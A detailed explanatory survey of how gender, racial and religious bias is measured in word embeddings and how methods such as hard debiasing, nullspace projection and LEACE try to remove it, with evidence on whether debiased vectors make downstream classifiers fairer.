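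Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak also complain that researchers rarely include control words, and this one is harder to answer. They added neutral words and ordinary human attributes to a published set of religious stereotypes. The word "muslim" lay closest to stereotypes of Muslims, but stereotypes of other religions also lay closer to it than the controls did. The words nearest to "priest" were ordinary human attributes. They propose replacing the single score with a statistical model that estimates each word's average distance from each kind of attribute and gives a range of plausible values. The ranges were fairly wide, and the average differences between stereotypes and controls were not very large.

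### Repeated and rival measurements

Training an embedding involves random choices, so a second run on the same text gives slightly different vectors. In *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*, Du, Fang and Nguyen (2021) trained 32 embeddings for each combination of text and method, varying only those random choices. Most words' gender scores were acceptably stable, though rare words were about ten times as likely as common ones to be very unstable. They also examined six of the 2017 lists, for maths, science, career, family and the arts, and found that words on the same list mostly behaved alike, which partly answers the worry about word lists, at least for gender.

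Different formulas for scoring gender bias agreed less well. By the measure of consistency that Du and colleagues used, agreement was low for most words, although the scores from different formulas still had correlations of between 0.84 and 0.92. One of the formulas was an alternative that Ethayarajh and colleagues had proposed, the relational inner product association (RIPA). For a single pair of words such as "woman" and "man", it is

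RIPA(w) = w · (x − y) / |x − y|

where w, x and y are the vectors of the word under test and of the pair. It doesn't divide by the lengths of x and y separately, and under idealised conditions researchers can compare it with a figure computed from the text itself. In word2vec vectors trained on Wikipedia, the average strength of the gender association for 68 stereotyped words was 0.45, against 0.25 in the text. For 200 neutral words, there was no significant change. But RIPA has no significance test, because the vectors alone don't record how many occurrences lie behind an association.

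Measures of bias can also disagree when the vectors change. Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi (2026), in *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?*, subtracted the gender direction from three embeddings. Neutral words then showed almost no lean along that direction, as expected, but WEAT scores fell slowly and unevenly. A low score on one measure therefore does not guarantee a low score on another. Lauscher, Glavaš and colleagues (2019), in *A General Framework for Implicit and Explicit Debiasing*, responded to such problems by using WEAT as one of five tests of bias.

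### Why analogies are weaker evidence

The analogy "man is to computer programmer as woman is to homemaker" did more than any effect size to make biased embeddings famous, but it is weaker evidence. The vectors for "man" and "woman" are fairly close together, so subtracting "man" from "programmer" and adding "woman" changes little, and the nearest word is often still "programmer". The standard procedure excludes every word in the question, so it can't return "programmer", the one answer that treats men and women alike.

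In *Fair is Better than Sensational: Man is to Doctor as Woman is to Doctor*, Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019) argue that the way researchers used analogies exaggerated some biases, which may not exist, and perhaps hid others. They still accept that embeddings contain human biases and that these need attention.

Selection adds to the problem, because an embedding yields many analogies and readers tend to hear about the striking ones. Bolukbasi and colleagues asked crowd workers to mark which of their analogies were stereotypes and which were nonsensical, a useful check that still depends on the raters' judgement. WEAT uses word lists fixed in advance and averages over all the words in them, and its score can be zero or indicate the opposite association.

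### Does the IAT predict behaviour?

WEAT's design and some of its authority come from the IAT, and psychologists disagree about how well the IAT predicts what people do. In 2009, Greenwald and three co-authors pooled 122 research reports and found an average correlation of 0.27 between IAT scores and behaviour, judgements or physical reactions. For studies of black and white Americans, the average was 0.24. In 2013, Oswald and colleagues pooled studies of racial and ethnic discrimination and found an average of about 0.15. They concluded that the IAT did no better than asking people about their attitudes. A correlation of 0.24 accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation in behaviour, and one of 0.15 for about 2 per cent.

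Defenders of the IAT replied in 2015 that even small correlations matter when they affect many people, or the same people repeatedly. The disagreement continues. *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* (Abramski, Rossetti and Stella, 2025) still cites evidence that implicit biases influence behaviour more than explicit ones do.

The dispute has little bearing on whether WEAT correctly describes a text. Word vectors can place women's names nearer to "family" than to "career" even if no IAT score ever predicted a hiring decision. But the dispute does weaken the further claim that, because an embedding matches the IAT, it contains what makes employers discriminate. The IAT also can't show whether biased vectors lead a program to make unfair decisions.

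### Which of the 2017 findings hold up

The results for flowers and insects, and for instruments and weapons, look reliable. The direction of the gender results is also fairly reliable, since it was the same in news text and in many other languages. The high frequency of "he" could produce the link between maths and men only if the maths words were also more frequent than the arts words, or differed from them in some similar way.

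The correlation of 0.90 between occupations' gender scores and women's share of the jobs doesn't depend on the WEAT effect size. Word frequency could explain it only if the rarer job titles were mostly for jobs that women do. Frequency could contribute, but it is unlikely to account for most of so strong a relationship.

The racial findings need more care, even though all three comparisons pointed the same way in both embeddings. Caliskan and colleagues dropped the rarest names but did not match the black and white names for frequency. The scores most plausibly reflect both a real association and an effect of name frequency, in unknown proportions.

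The result for young and old people's names is even weaker because it did not appear in the news embedding, and the result for mental illness is based on only six words.

Comparisons of the size of a bias between regions, decades or languages are the most likely to mislead, because differences in word frequency can be mistaken for differences in attitude. Before concluding that one body of text is more sexist than another, a researcher should check whether it simply mentions women less often.

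## Can bias be removed from the word vectors themselves?

Engineers can remove some of the bias from word vectors. In 2016 Bolukbasi and colleagues published a method that places every supposedly neutral word at the same distance from "he" as from "she". Much of the stereotype survives, because "nurse" stays close to "receptionist" and other words that were also closer to "she" before the correction. Later methods remove more, and one has a mathematical guarantee, but it covers only the simplest kind of classifier.

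### Finding the gender direction

The method starts with pairs of words whose meanings differ mainly in gender. Bolukbasi and colleagues used ten: she/he, her/his, woman/man, Mary/John, herself/himself, daughter/son, mother/father, gal/guy, girl/boy and female/male. Subtracting one word's vector from the other's gives a difference vector for each pair. If the words in each pair differed only in gender, the ten difference vectors would be the same. They vary, partly because "man" is also an exclamation and a verb (as in "man a station"), and partly because word counts from any finite text are noisy.

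To find what the differences have in common, the researchers used principal component analysis, a standard technique for finding the line along which a set of vectors varies most. They measured how far each word lies from the midpoint of its pair and combined the results in a matrix:

C = Σᵢ Σ (w − μᵢ)ᵀ(w − μᵢ) / 2

Here μᵢ is the midpoint of pair i, and the inner sum runs over the pair's two words. The leading direction of C is the gender direction g, a vector of length 1. It accounted for far more of the variation than any other direction.

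The dot product w · g then measures how far a word leans toward male or female. For 327 occupations in the news embedding, the absolute cosine with g averaged 0.08, which isn't large, since two random directions in 300 dimensions would average about 0.05. The clear stereotypes are at the extremes, where "homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist" lean most female and "maestro", "skipper" and "protege" most male.

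### Neutralise, then equalise

The first change, neutralising, subtracts a word's gender component and restores the vector's length to 1:

w′ = (w − (w · g)g) / |w − (w · g)g|

Words like "brother" should keep their gender, so Bolukbasi and colleagues drew up a list of exceptions. They used dictionary definitions to find 218 gender-specific words, then trained a classifier on these to pick out 6,449 among the embedding's 3 million entries. They treated everything else as neutral. They acknowledge that the choice is partly subjective and mention "rabbi" and "beard" as awkward cases.

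In a toy embedding with three numbers per word, the gender direction is (1, 0, 0), and a positive first number means a word leans male. "Nurse" is (−0.6, 0.8, 0). Neutralising sets the first number to 0, and rescaling to length 1 gives (0, 1, 0).

This doesn't yet put "nurse" midway between "he" and "she". Suppose "he" is (0.6, 0, 0.8) and "she" is (−0.8, 0.6, 0). The new vector for "nurse" has a similarity of 0 to "he" and 0.6 to "she", because the two pronouns also differ in their second and third numbers.

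The second change, equalising, deals with this. For each pair of gendered words, the program takes the midpoint and removes its gender component, which leaves a vector ν. Both words receive ν as their shared part, plus equal and opposite amounts of gender:

w′ = ν ± √(1 − |ν|²) g

In the toy case, ν is (0, 0.3, 0.4) and the square root is 0.87. "He" becomes (0.87, 0.3, 0.4) and "she" becomes (−0.87, 0.3, 0.4), so "nurse" has a similarity of 0.3 to both.

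This always works because, after equalising, the difference e₁ − e₂ between the two word vectors of a pair is a multiple of g. A neutralised word w has no component along g, so w · (e₁ − e₂) = 0, and therefore w · e₁ = w · e₂. All the vectors have length 1, so the squared distance |w − e|² equals 2 − 2(w · e), and w is also equally distant from e₁ and e₂.

Equalising also wipes out some useful differences. English speakers "grandfather" a regulation but never "grandmother" one, and a program that predicts text ought to know this. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore offered a softer variant, which multiplies every vector by a single matrix T, chosen to make this sum as small as possible:

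‖(TW)ᵀ(TW) − WᵀW‖² + λ‖(TN)ᵀ(Tg)‖²

W contains all the word vectors, and N contains the neutral ones. The first term penalises changes in the similarities between words, and the second penalises any lean that remains in the neutral words. The number λ sets the balance between them. A very large λ gives the same result as neutralising. The researchers set λ to 0.2.

To test the result, they automatically generated the 150 best analogies for "she" and "he" and asked crowd workers to judge them. The share of analogies that most of the workers judging them saw as gender stereotypes fell from 19 per cent before debiasing to 6 per cent after the hard version. The soft version was less effective. The hard version also changed the completion of "he is to doctor as she is to" from "nurse" to "physician". The quality of the vectors hardly changed. Scores on two tests of word similarity went from 62.3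 to 62.4 and from 54.5 to 54.1, and the score on an analogy test stayed at 57.0.

The fall from 19 to 6 per cent is weaker evidence than it seems. The program scored each pair of words by how closely the difference between their vectors matched the difference between those for "she" and "he". After hard debiasing, the formula gives any two neutralised words a score of zero, so the test was almost certain to show an improvement.

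### Words that still keep the same company

The toy embedding also shows what the method misses. Let "receptionist" be (−0.5, 0.7, 0.51) and "engineer" be (0.6, 0.1, 0.794). At the start, "nurse" has a similarity of 0.86 to "receptionist" and −0.28 to "engineer". After neutralising, the figures are 0.81 and 0.12. None of the three words now leans either way, but "nurse" is still much closer to "receptionist" than to "engineer". (In this tiny example "receptionist" and "engineer" also end up fairly close, at 0.69, because only two dimensions remain. A real table would have 299.)

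Bolukbasi and colleagues were aware of such links, which they called indirect bias. Their measure of it, the one that attributed 67 per cent of the link between "receptionist" and "softball" to gender, is the share of a similarity that disappears along with the gender direction:

β(w, v) = (similarity before − similarity after) / similarity before

For "nurse" and "receptionist" in the toy case, β is only 6 per cent. But β counts only what lies along g. Suppose the second number in each vector reflects words about caring and serving, which writers use more often around women. Then part of the link between "nurse" and "receptionist" would come from gender, but β would not include it.

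Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, measured how much of this remains in real embeddings. They tested the hard-debiased news vectors and gender-neutral GloVe (GN-GloVe), which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2018. GN-GloVe adds terms to GloVe's training formula that push gender information into the last number of each vector, which engineers can then drop.

In their first experiment, Gonen and Goldberg took the 500 most male-leaning and 500 most female-leaning words in the original vectors, excluding words like "mother" that are gendered by definition. They then had a program sort the debiased vectors for these words into two clusters without using gender labels. For the hard-debiased vectors, the clusters matched the original lean of 92.5 per cent of the words.

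Next they trained a classifier on 1,000 words to predict each word's original lean and tested it on 4,000 others. They also counted how many of each word's nearest neighbours had originally leaned male, and checked how strongly this count correlated with the word's own original lean.

| Test | News vectors, before | News vectors, hard-debiased | Ordinary GloVe | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters match original lean | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
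| Classifier predicts original lean | 98.3% | 88.9% | 98.7% | 96.5% |
| Correlation of lean with neighbours, all words | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |
| Correlation of lean with neighbours, professions | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |

They also repeated three of the WEAT comparisons from 2017, using men's and women's names throughout because both methods handle words such as "girl" and "brother" well. The associations with careers and family, maths and arts, and science and arts were still statistically significant in both embeddings. The weakest evidence was for science and arts in the hard-debiased vectors (p = 0.047). These p-values don't measure how much weaker the associations had become.

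Gonen and Goldberg conclude that the gender direction is a good indicator of bias but does not determine it. They consider stereotyped analogies "party tricks" and worry more about programs that screen CVs. If such a program learns from past decisions to favour some male-leaning words, it can extend that preference to nearby words, even though no word leans towards "he" any longer. Subtracting g therefore does little to solve the problem of proxies.

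### How much clustering is too much?

Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest one reason why the clusters survive. They proved that, under idealised conditions, subtraction gives the same vectors as training on unbiased text, meaning text in which every other word is equally associated with both members of each listed pair. The proof holds only if engineers remove every direction in which the listed pairs differ and don't change the vectors' lengths beforehand. Bolukbasi and colleagues removed only the leading direction and set all lengths to 1 first. Even when the conditions hold, the result applies only to the listed pairs, so a word balanced between "man" and "woman" may still be unbalanced between "policeman" and "policewoman".

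A longer list of pairs would not solve the whole problem, because some stereotypes link two words that are both neutral by definition. George, Chew and Needell give the example of "handsome" and "engineer" in *Detecting and Mitigating Indirect Stereotypes in Word Embeddings*. Writers use both words mostly for men, so they appear together more often than "sentimental" and "engineer", although people don't think of engineers as especially handsome. The link appears even in sentences that don't mention the engineer's sex.

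However, George and colleagues also question the clustering test. They point out that a word's ordinary meaning often gives a clue to its stereotype, so nobody knows how scattered the words should be. The words in the experiment support this point. The most female-leaning included "bra", "breastfeeding" and "mums", and the most male-leaning included "rookie" and "training camp". An embedding that didn't group "bra" with "breastfeeding", or sports terms with each other, would be a bad embedding. The 92.5 per cent figure therefore overstates how much stereotype remains. It is still a fair warning about proxies, because a program can exploit a cluster whether or not its words belong together.

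George and colleagues' own remedy is to alter the word counts before training. Suppose that a text calls engineers handsome three times as often when they are men, and that two-thirds of its engineers are men. If only half were men, "handsome" would appear with "engineer" at the following fraction of its present rate:

(½ × 3 + ½ × 1) / (⅔ × 3 + ⅓ × 1) = 6/7

The method applies a correction of this kind to every pair of words in which at least one should be neutral:

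P(a, b′) ≈ Σₓ P(a | b, s = x) P(s = x) P(b)

The term b′ stands for an imaginary version of word b with the same meaning and no gender association, and s records whether the surrounding words lean male, female or neither. GloVe then learns from the corrected counts. This weakened some of the indirect stereotypes that George and colleagues tested, but slightly reduced the quality of the vectors. The method depends on judging gender from nearby words, and many passages contain few clues.

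### Removing whatever a linear classifier can find

Another response to the surviving clusters was to stop choosing the gender directions by hand. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, let a program search for them. Their method, iterative nullspace projection, relies on linear classifiers, which multiply each number in a vector by a weight, add up the results and compare the total with a threshold. It has three steps:

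1. Train a linear classifier to tell male-leaning words from female-leaning ones.
2. Subtract from every vector its component along the direction that the classifier uses.
3. Train a new classifier on the altered vectors, and repeat until a new one can do no better than guess.

The second step makes the classifier useless, because its weighted total is now the same for every word. The "nullspace" is the set of vectors for which that total is zero. But the word vectors hold information about gender in many directions, so the next classifier usually finds another direction that works nearly as well.

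Before Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds on GloVe vectors, a linear classifier could separate male-leaning from female-leaning words perfectly. Afterwards its accuracy was 49.3 per cent, no better than chance. Removing ten directions learned from data cut accuracy to 54.4 per cent, while removing ten that came from hand-picked pairs such as "she" and "he" cut it only to 80.7 per cent.

The results on the tests from *Lipstick on a Pig* were mixed. The two clusters were no longer related to gender, and none of the three WEAT associations was significant, but the correlation between a profession's original lean and that of its neighbours fell only from 0.852 to 0.734. These results are consistent. A program that sorts vectors into two clusters around their averages always divides them with a flat boundary, as a linear classifier does. Once no flat boundary can separate male-leaning from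 female-leaning words, the two clusters can't match gender either. But small groups of similar words can survive throughout the space, so a word's neighbours can still share its original lean.

Thirty-five rounds may also be more than necessary. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that a single well-chosen subtraction protects against linear classifiers about as well and changes the neighbours of randomly chosen words less. Using many rounds did give better WEAT scores.

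*LEACE* (2023) explains why one subtraction can be enough. It proves that a linear predictor can learn nothing about a trait from a set of vectors if and only if every group has the same average vector. Part of the proof uses the fact that a linear predictor's average score for a group equals its score for the group's average vector. Engineers normally train classifiers with a convex penalty for errors, so replacing a group's varied scores with their average never increases the expected penalty. No linear predictor can therefore beat one that gives everyone in a group the same score. If the groups' average vectors are equal, that score is the same for all groups, so the predictor does no better than guessing without using the vector.

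To protect a trait against linear predictors, then, it is enough to make the averages equal. Many changes would do this, including setting every vector to zero. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the linear edit that does it while moving the vectors as little as possible, measured by the average squared distance:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

In this formula, μ is the average of all the vectors. W rescales the space so that the vectors vary equally in every direction, P picks out the direction in which the groups' averages differ, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. For a trait with two values, the formula removes a single direction. In a test on biographies, using vectors from the early language model BERT, it reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender to chance. It also changed the vectors much less than iterative nullspace projection did.

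### What the guarantee leaves open

The claim that no linear classifier can recover the removed information has several limits. First, the averages are exactly equal only for the vectors engineers used to fit the formula. For new words or documents, they will be close to equal at best.

The guarantee is also limited to classifiers trained with a convex penalty, and a different rule can sometimes do better with the same vectors. Suppose every male-leaning word has a linear score of 0, while two-thirds of the female-leaning words score 1 and the other third score −2. Both groups average 0, but a rule that labels every word scoring above 0.5 as female and the rest as male would correctly label all the male-leaning words and two-thirds of the female-leaning ones.

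Nonlinear classifiers are a more serious problem. For example, suppose that vectors with two numbers each lie at the four corners of a square, with female-leaning words at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and male-leaning words at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). If each corner has the same number of words, both groups average (0, 0) and no straight line can separate them. But multiplying the two numbers gives 1 for every female-leaning word and −1 for every male-leaning one, and even a small neural network can learn a rule like this. Ravfogel and colleagues found that a network with one hidden layer still recovered gender from their vectors with 85 per cent accuracy after the 35 rounds. Another nonlinear classifier, of the type Gonen and Goldberg had used, did no better than chance, so one classifier's failure is weak evidence that gender has been removed.

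Even an ordinary linear model can recover the trait if it has several categories to choose from. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022) show this with the same square in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*. Suppose a program sorts applicants into four jobs, each corresponding to one corner. The program can identify the corner by computing four linear scores and picking the highest. Anyone who sees the predicted job can then work out the applicant's gender, although the vectors were supposedly free of it. They also proved that, under certain assumptions, predictions with only two categories can't reveal the trait this way. The four-job case is an artificial example, and real data will seldom be so neat.

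The last difficulty arises when the trait is related to the task. A program might be unable to detect gender across all applicants but still tell male nurses from female nurses. Ravfogel and colleagues noticed this in 2020 and adapted their method by training each classifier within a single profession. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, November 2026) proved that if the trait and the task are associated, no edit can hide the trait from linear predictors both overall and within each category while keeping any linear information about the task.

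A small calculation shows why. Say that 60 per cent of the women in a set of CVs are nurses, and 10 per cent of the men. Take any linear score, and suppose that the trait is hidden within each category, so that male and female nurses have the same average score, n, and male and female non-nurses the same average, m. The gap between women's and men's overall averages is then

(0.6n + 0.4m) − (0.1n + 0.9m) = 0.5(n − m)

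Hiding gender overall as well requires this gap to be zero, so n must equal m. But then the score no longer distinguishes nurses from anyone else. The experiments by He and colleagues used images, not words. After LEACE, linear and other classifiers could still detect traits within task categories for all four image models tested on photographs of celebrities. The proof applies to vectors of any kind, and occupations are strongly associated with gender, so word embeddings face the same choice.

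*Shielded Representations* (2023) tries to extend erasure to nonlinear classifiers by using neural networks in the repeated search, in place of linear classifiers, and using their gradients to decide how to move each vector. No comparable guarantee exists for such methods. *LEACE* conjectures that a trait cannot be hidden from every nonlinear classifier without damaging the vectors, unless one knows in detail how the data was generated.

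### The cost of removing more

If one direction isn't enough, engineers might remove several. In a June 2026 study comparing measures of bias, Kresin and colleagues also examined how doing so affects the rest of the embedding. They applied principal component analysis to gendered word pairs in GloVe, word2vec and FastText, a related method that also uses parts of words. The first component accounted for about 48 per cent of the variation among the pairs, the first five for nearly 80 per cent, and the first ten for more than 93 per cent.

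Subtracting the first component, the gender direction, nearly eliminated direct bias (the average lean of neutral words along that direction) but changed WEAT scores unevenly. When components were removed one at a time, only the first had much effect on direct bias, and none had much effect on WEAT scores, so the associations that WEAT detects seem to be spread across many directions.

The result for direct bias is largely expected, because the measure is a word's component along almost exactly the direction that the researchers had subtracted. The WEAT result is more informative, because the subtraction does not necessarily raise or lower WEAT scores.

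Kresin and colleagues measured the damage by calculating how far the average vector moved and how many of each word's nearest neighbours stayed the same. The vectors moved further with each component removed, which was inevitable because every step subtracts something new. The neighbours also changed more, which is better evidence of damage, but changed neighbours aren't always worse. After Ravfogel and colleagues' 35 rounds, the similarities between GloVe vectors agreed better with human judgements, apparently because some of what they removed had been distorting those similarities. The correlation on one standard test rose from 0.373 to 0.489.

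Subtracting the gender direction can also weaken associations that are true by definition. *OSCaR* (2020) gives the example of the link between "pregnant" and "mother", which a program may need to work out whom a pronoun refers to. Its alternative keeps gender in the word vectors but changes the angle between two concepts, such as gender and occupation, until they are perpendicular. Other vectors move less or not at all. In the paper's tests, this reduced bias about as well as subtraction did and kept more of the legitimate associations. Someone has to choose which two concepts to separate, so the method does not protect against stereotypes that nobody has thought of.

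### Race, religion and combined groups

These methods treat gender as having two values, with plenty of matching word pairs. Race and religion have more than two values, and few of their words form neat sets. In *Black is to Criminal as Caucasian is to Police*, Manzini, Lim and colleagues (2019) extended the 2016 method to categories like these. They replaced the pairs with larger sets containing one word for each group, subtracted each set's average vector from the vectors of its words, and applied principal component analysis to the differences. The leading components form a "bias subspace", which can have several dimensions. Neutralising and equalising then work as before.

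They tried this on word2vec vectors trained on 56 million sentences by American Reddit users. To measure the result, they averaged the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between words for the groups and words for stereotypes about them. A score of 1 would mean the two sets of words were, on average, unrelated.

| Bias | Before | Hard debiasing | Soft debiasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.623 | 0.700 | 0.747 |
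| Race | 0.892 | 0.925 | 0.985 |
| Religion | 0.859 | 0.934 | 0.894 |

All the scores moved towards 1, and the changes were statistically significant. The soft version did better for gender and race, contrary to what Bolukbasi and colleagues had found with analogies. But the score is an average over all groups and stereotypes, so it doesn't show whether the embedding now treats the groups alike. It would also rise if every group moved away from every stereotype by the same amount, leaving the differences between groups unchanged.

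Manzini and colleagues repeated Gonen and Goldberg's neighbour test and found that words with similar racial or religious associations still clustered. Removing more dimensions reduced the clustering. They also warn that their word lists come from American research and may not suit other countries. With three or more groups, a word's position along a component is harder to interpret. A word far along the gender direction is clearly male or female, but a word far along a racial component might be associated with any of several groups.

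Each of these corrections needs its own list of words for the groups in question. *Social-Group-Agnostic Word Embedding Debiasing via the Stereotype Content Model* (2022) tries to avoid this by using a theory from social psychology that people judge every group by how warm and how competent it seems. The method finds directions for warmth and competence from pairs of opposites, such as "sociable" and "unsociable" or "able" and "unable", and removes those directions instead of one for gender or race. In principle, a single correction then works for any group. But the method assumes that warmth and competence capture the stereotypes that matter, and cultures differ in how they judge social behaviour.

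People also belong to several groups at once, and the stereotypes about black women are not simply those about women added to those about black people. Kocadag, Ziabari and Alsahag applied the warmth and competence method to more than 1,600 combinations of a gender word and a race word in *Assessing the quality and coherence of word embeddings after SCM-based intersectional bias mitigation* (January 2026). Word embeddings seldom have an entry for such a combination, so the researchers built one by either adding the two words' vectors or joining them end to end.

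Kocadag and colleagues then checked whether debiasing changed the order in which the combined identities ranked by similarity to words for warmth and competence. The correlation between the rankings before and after was close to 1 for all three embeddings they used. They take this as a sign that the correction preserved the structure of the embedding. But it is hard to count this as a success for debiasing, because an identity that was closer than another to "unintelligent" at the start probably still is. They did not measure how much bias remained.

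Analogies gave less even results. With GloVe, the debiased vectors completed 19 per cent of analogies correctly for race and 24 per cent for gender, but only 11 per cent for combined identities. With ConceptNet Numberbatch, an embedding that also draws on a database of facts, the debiased vectors did about as well on combined identities as on single ones. The many combinations had no natural opposites, so Kocadag and colleagues paired them at random, which makes the analogies difficult to interpret.

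A vector for black women made by adding two word vectors can't capture a stereotype that applies to black women in particular and not to women or black people in general, because its dot product with any other word's vector is just the sum of the two separate dot products. To study such a stereotype, researchers would need vectors learned from passages about black women, which the usual embeddings, with one entry per word, don't provide.

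## Do debiased vectors lead to fairer decisions?

Researchers have often found that debiasing word vectors does little to make the decisions of programs that use them fairer, and in one experiment the standard correction made the decisions less fair. One reason is that a classifier computes its scores from the vectors but also learns from examples of its own task, which can teach it the same stereotype again. Corrections have worked better when they removed the particular association that the program would otherwise have used.

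### Predicting occupations from biographies

Prost, Thain and Bolukbasi (2019) tested the method that Bolukbasi had helped to invent in *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification*. They used 397,340 short biographies from the web, each labelled with the person's gender and one of 28 occupations. They trained a neural network to predict the occupation from the text, with each word represented by a fixed GloVe vector of 100 numbers. An employer who used such a program to search for surgeons would miss any whose biographies it misclassified.

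To measure fairness, the researchers compared true positive rates for men and women. For surgeons, this rate is the share of actual surgeons whom the program labels as surgeons. If it recognises 80 of 100 male surgeons and 65 of 100 female surgeons, the gap is 15 percentage points. The researchers averaged the size of the gap across all 28 occupations, regardless of which gender it favoured. They also trained a second classifier to guess each person's gender from the network's internal summary of the biography.

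| Version | Occupations predicted correctly | Average gap in true positive rates | Genders guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GloVe | 81.8% | 9.1 points | 86% |
| Gendered words deleted from the text | 80.4% | 7.0 points | 68% |
| Standard debiasing | 80.7% | 11.9 points | 88% |
| Strong debiasing | 81.7% | 6.9 points | 66% |

Standard debiasing widened the gap because it gave the network a clearer signal of gender. About 95 per cent of the words in a biography are neutral, but in ordinary GloVe vectors they still lean slightly towards one gender. Averaged over a biography, these leanings obscure the few words that do indicate gender. The average position along the gender direction was −0.166 for men's biographies and −0.138 for women's, with so much variation that the two groups overlapped. Standard debiasing removes the lean of the neutral words but keeps that of "he", "she"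 and similar words, which then separate the two groups clearly and make it easier for the network to learn that nurses tend to be women.

The remedy, strong debiasing, was to treat every word as neutral, even "he" and "she". After equalising, such a pair differs only along the gender direction, so removing that direction too makes the two vectors identical. This narrowed the gap about as much as deleting the gendered words did, and lost much less accuracy. Both steps mattered. When the gender direction was removed from every word but the pairs were not equalised, the gap was 10.3 points, larger than with no correction, probably because "he" and "she" also differ in other directions.

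Even strong debiasing left three-quarters of the original gap. The second classifier still guessed gender correctly for 66 per cent of people, compared with about 54 per cent for always guessing the more common gender. Prost and colleagues tested only one network design and reported no margins of error, so the difference between 7.0 and 6.9 points means little.

### Bias scores and bias in applications

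Building an application to test every correction is laborious, so many researchers report a bias score for the vectors instead. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020), Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues counted 34 conference papers published since the start of 2020 that used WEAT or its counterpart for sentences. They knew of no research confirming that a better score led to a fairer application.

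To test whether WEAT predicts unfair decisions, researchers trained hundreds of models. They made word2vec and fastText embeddings more or less biased, either by removing certain sentences from the training text or by moving the finished vectors, for instance pushing "she" and "housekeeper" further apart or closer together. For each version, they calculated the WEAT effect size and measured how much better a program using the vectors performed for one group than for another. If WEAT predicted unfair decisions, the two numbers would rise and fall together.

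One program worked out whom a pronoun refers to. In "The nurse treated the farmer because she was screaming", "she" refers to the farmer, but a biased program is more likely to pick the nurse. WEAT scores had a moderate positive correlation with this program's bias when it used word2vec, but no significant correlation when it used fastText.

The other programs detected hate speech in English and Spanish tweets, and WEAT did not predict how biased they were. In English, the overall results showed no relationship between WEAT scores and the program's bias. For one measure, the correlation was positive when the researchers had altered the vectors and negative when they had altered the text. In Spanish, they found no overall positive correlation for bias against women or against migrants. The choice of embedding method could also reverse a bias. Before any alteration, the English program's precision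 (the share of flagged tweets that were hate speech) was 10 points higher for hate speech against men than against women with fastText, but 4 points lower with word2vec.

Part of the problem was that the scores and the applications' tests measured different things. WEAT's gender tests and the pronoun test both use words about careers, but abuse on Twitter has little to do with careers. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with word lists taken from the applications' own tests. The correlation was moderate to high for pronouns, but still close to zero for hate speech. Even when the WEAT score was zero, the pronoun program's accuracy differed by about 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, between stereotyped and counter-stereotyped sentences.

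Results for language models also depend on what researchers measure. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) re-examined an internal bias score that had correlated strongly with bias in applications when researchers computed both from the same dataset. When the score came from a different dataset, it accounted for only 2.5 per cent of the variation in that bias. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) compared several internal scores with bias on the biographies task. A variant of WEAT tracked that bias well and a popular benchmark of stereotyped sentences tracked it less well, but the comparison covered only five models.

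### What a model learns from its final task

Engineers usually pre-train a language model on a huge body of general text, then fine-tune it on examples of a particular task. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) asked whether correcting the model between these two stages makes the final classifier fairer. They used RoBERTa, an early language model, and a version of the biographies without pronouns.

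The correction, which resembled standard debiasing, reduced the model's tendency to associate certain jobs with "he" or "she", but had almost no effect on the classifier. Even at 50 times the normal strength, the gaps across occupations had a correlation of 0.96 with the original gaps. The classifier was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon whose biography had used "he" as one whose biography had used "she".

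A more drastic test skipped pre-training and started the models from random numbers. These models were trained only on the biographies, yet their gaps had a correlation of 0.93 with those of the pre-trained model. The classifier could learn nearly the whole pattern from the biographies alone, even without pronouns, because other words served as proxies.

Steed and colleagues also estimated how much each source of bias mattered. Where the share of women's biographies in an occupation was 10 per cent higher, the ratio of women's true positive rate to men's was about 6.5 per cent higher. That ratio changed by only 0.5 per cent with a reduction in the pre-trained model's bias as large as the one the correction had achieved for nurses. Yet giving each occupation equal numbers of men's and women's biographies also didn't help, and the resulting gaps had a correlation of 0.94 with the original ones.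 Balancing the numbers didn't change the wording of the biographies, so the proxies remained.

Pre-training mattered more in their other task, flagging toxic comments on Wikipedia discussion pages. The classifier tended to flag harmless comments that mentioned certain groups, and treated the single word "gay" as toxic. Removing every mention of such groups from the fine-tuning comments barely changed this pattern in the pre-trained model. The correlation with the original pattern was 0.93, compared with only 0.09 in a model without pre-training. With no examples of "gay" in the fine-tuning data, RoBERTa apparently relied on how people use the word on the web.

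### A classifier that marked down names

Word vectors have the most influence when the training examples for a task contain nothing about a particular group. Caliskan and colleagues imagined a crude sentiment program that would rate sentences lower for containing African-American names. The developer Speer built one in a tutorial, and ConceptNet's 2017 blog post *You weren't supposed to actually implement it, Google* follows up on it.

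Speer took GloVe vectors and a standard list of positive and negative words, such as "easygoing" and "totalitarian", and trained a simple classifier to tell them apart. It was right for 95 per cent of the words that Speer had held back for testing. To rate a sentence, the program averaged the scores of its words:

| Sentence | Score |
|---|---|
| My name is Emily | 2.23 |
| My name is Yvette | 0.98 |
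| My name is Shaniqua | −0.47 |
| Let's go get Italian food | 2.04 |
| Let's go get Mexican food | 0.39 |

Speer had not trained the program on any rated names or restaurants, so it could rate "Shaniqua" only by the position of the name's vector. An association that WEAT detects in the vectors therefore directly affected the program's output.

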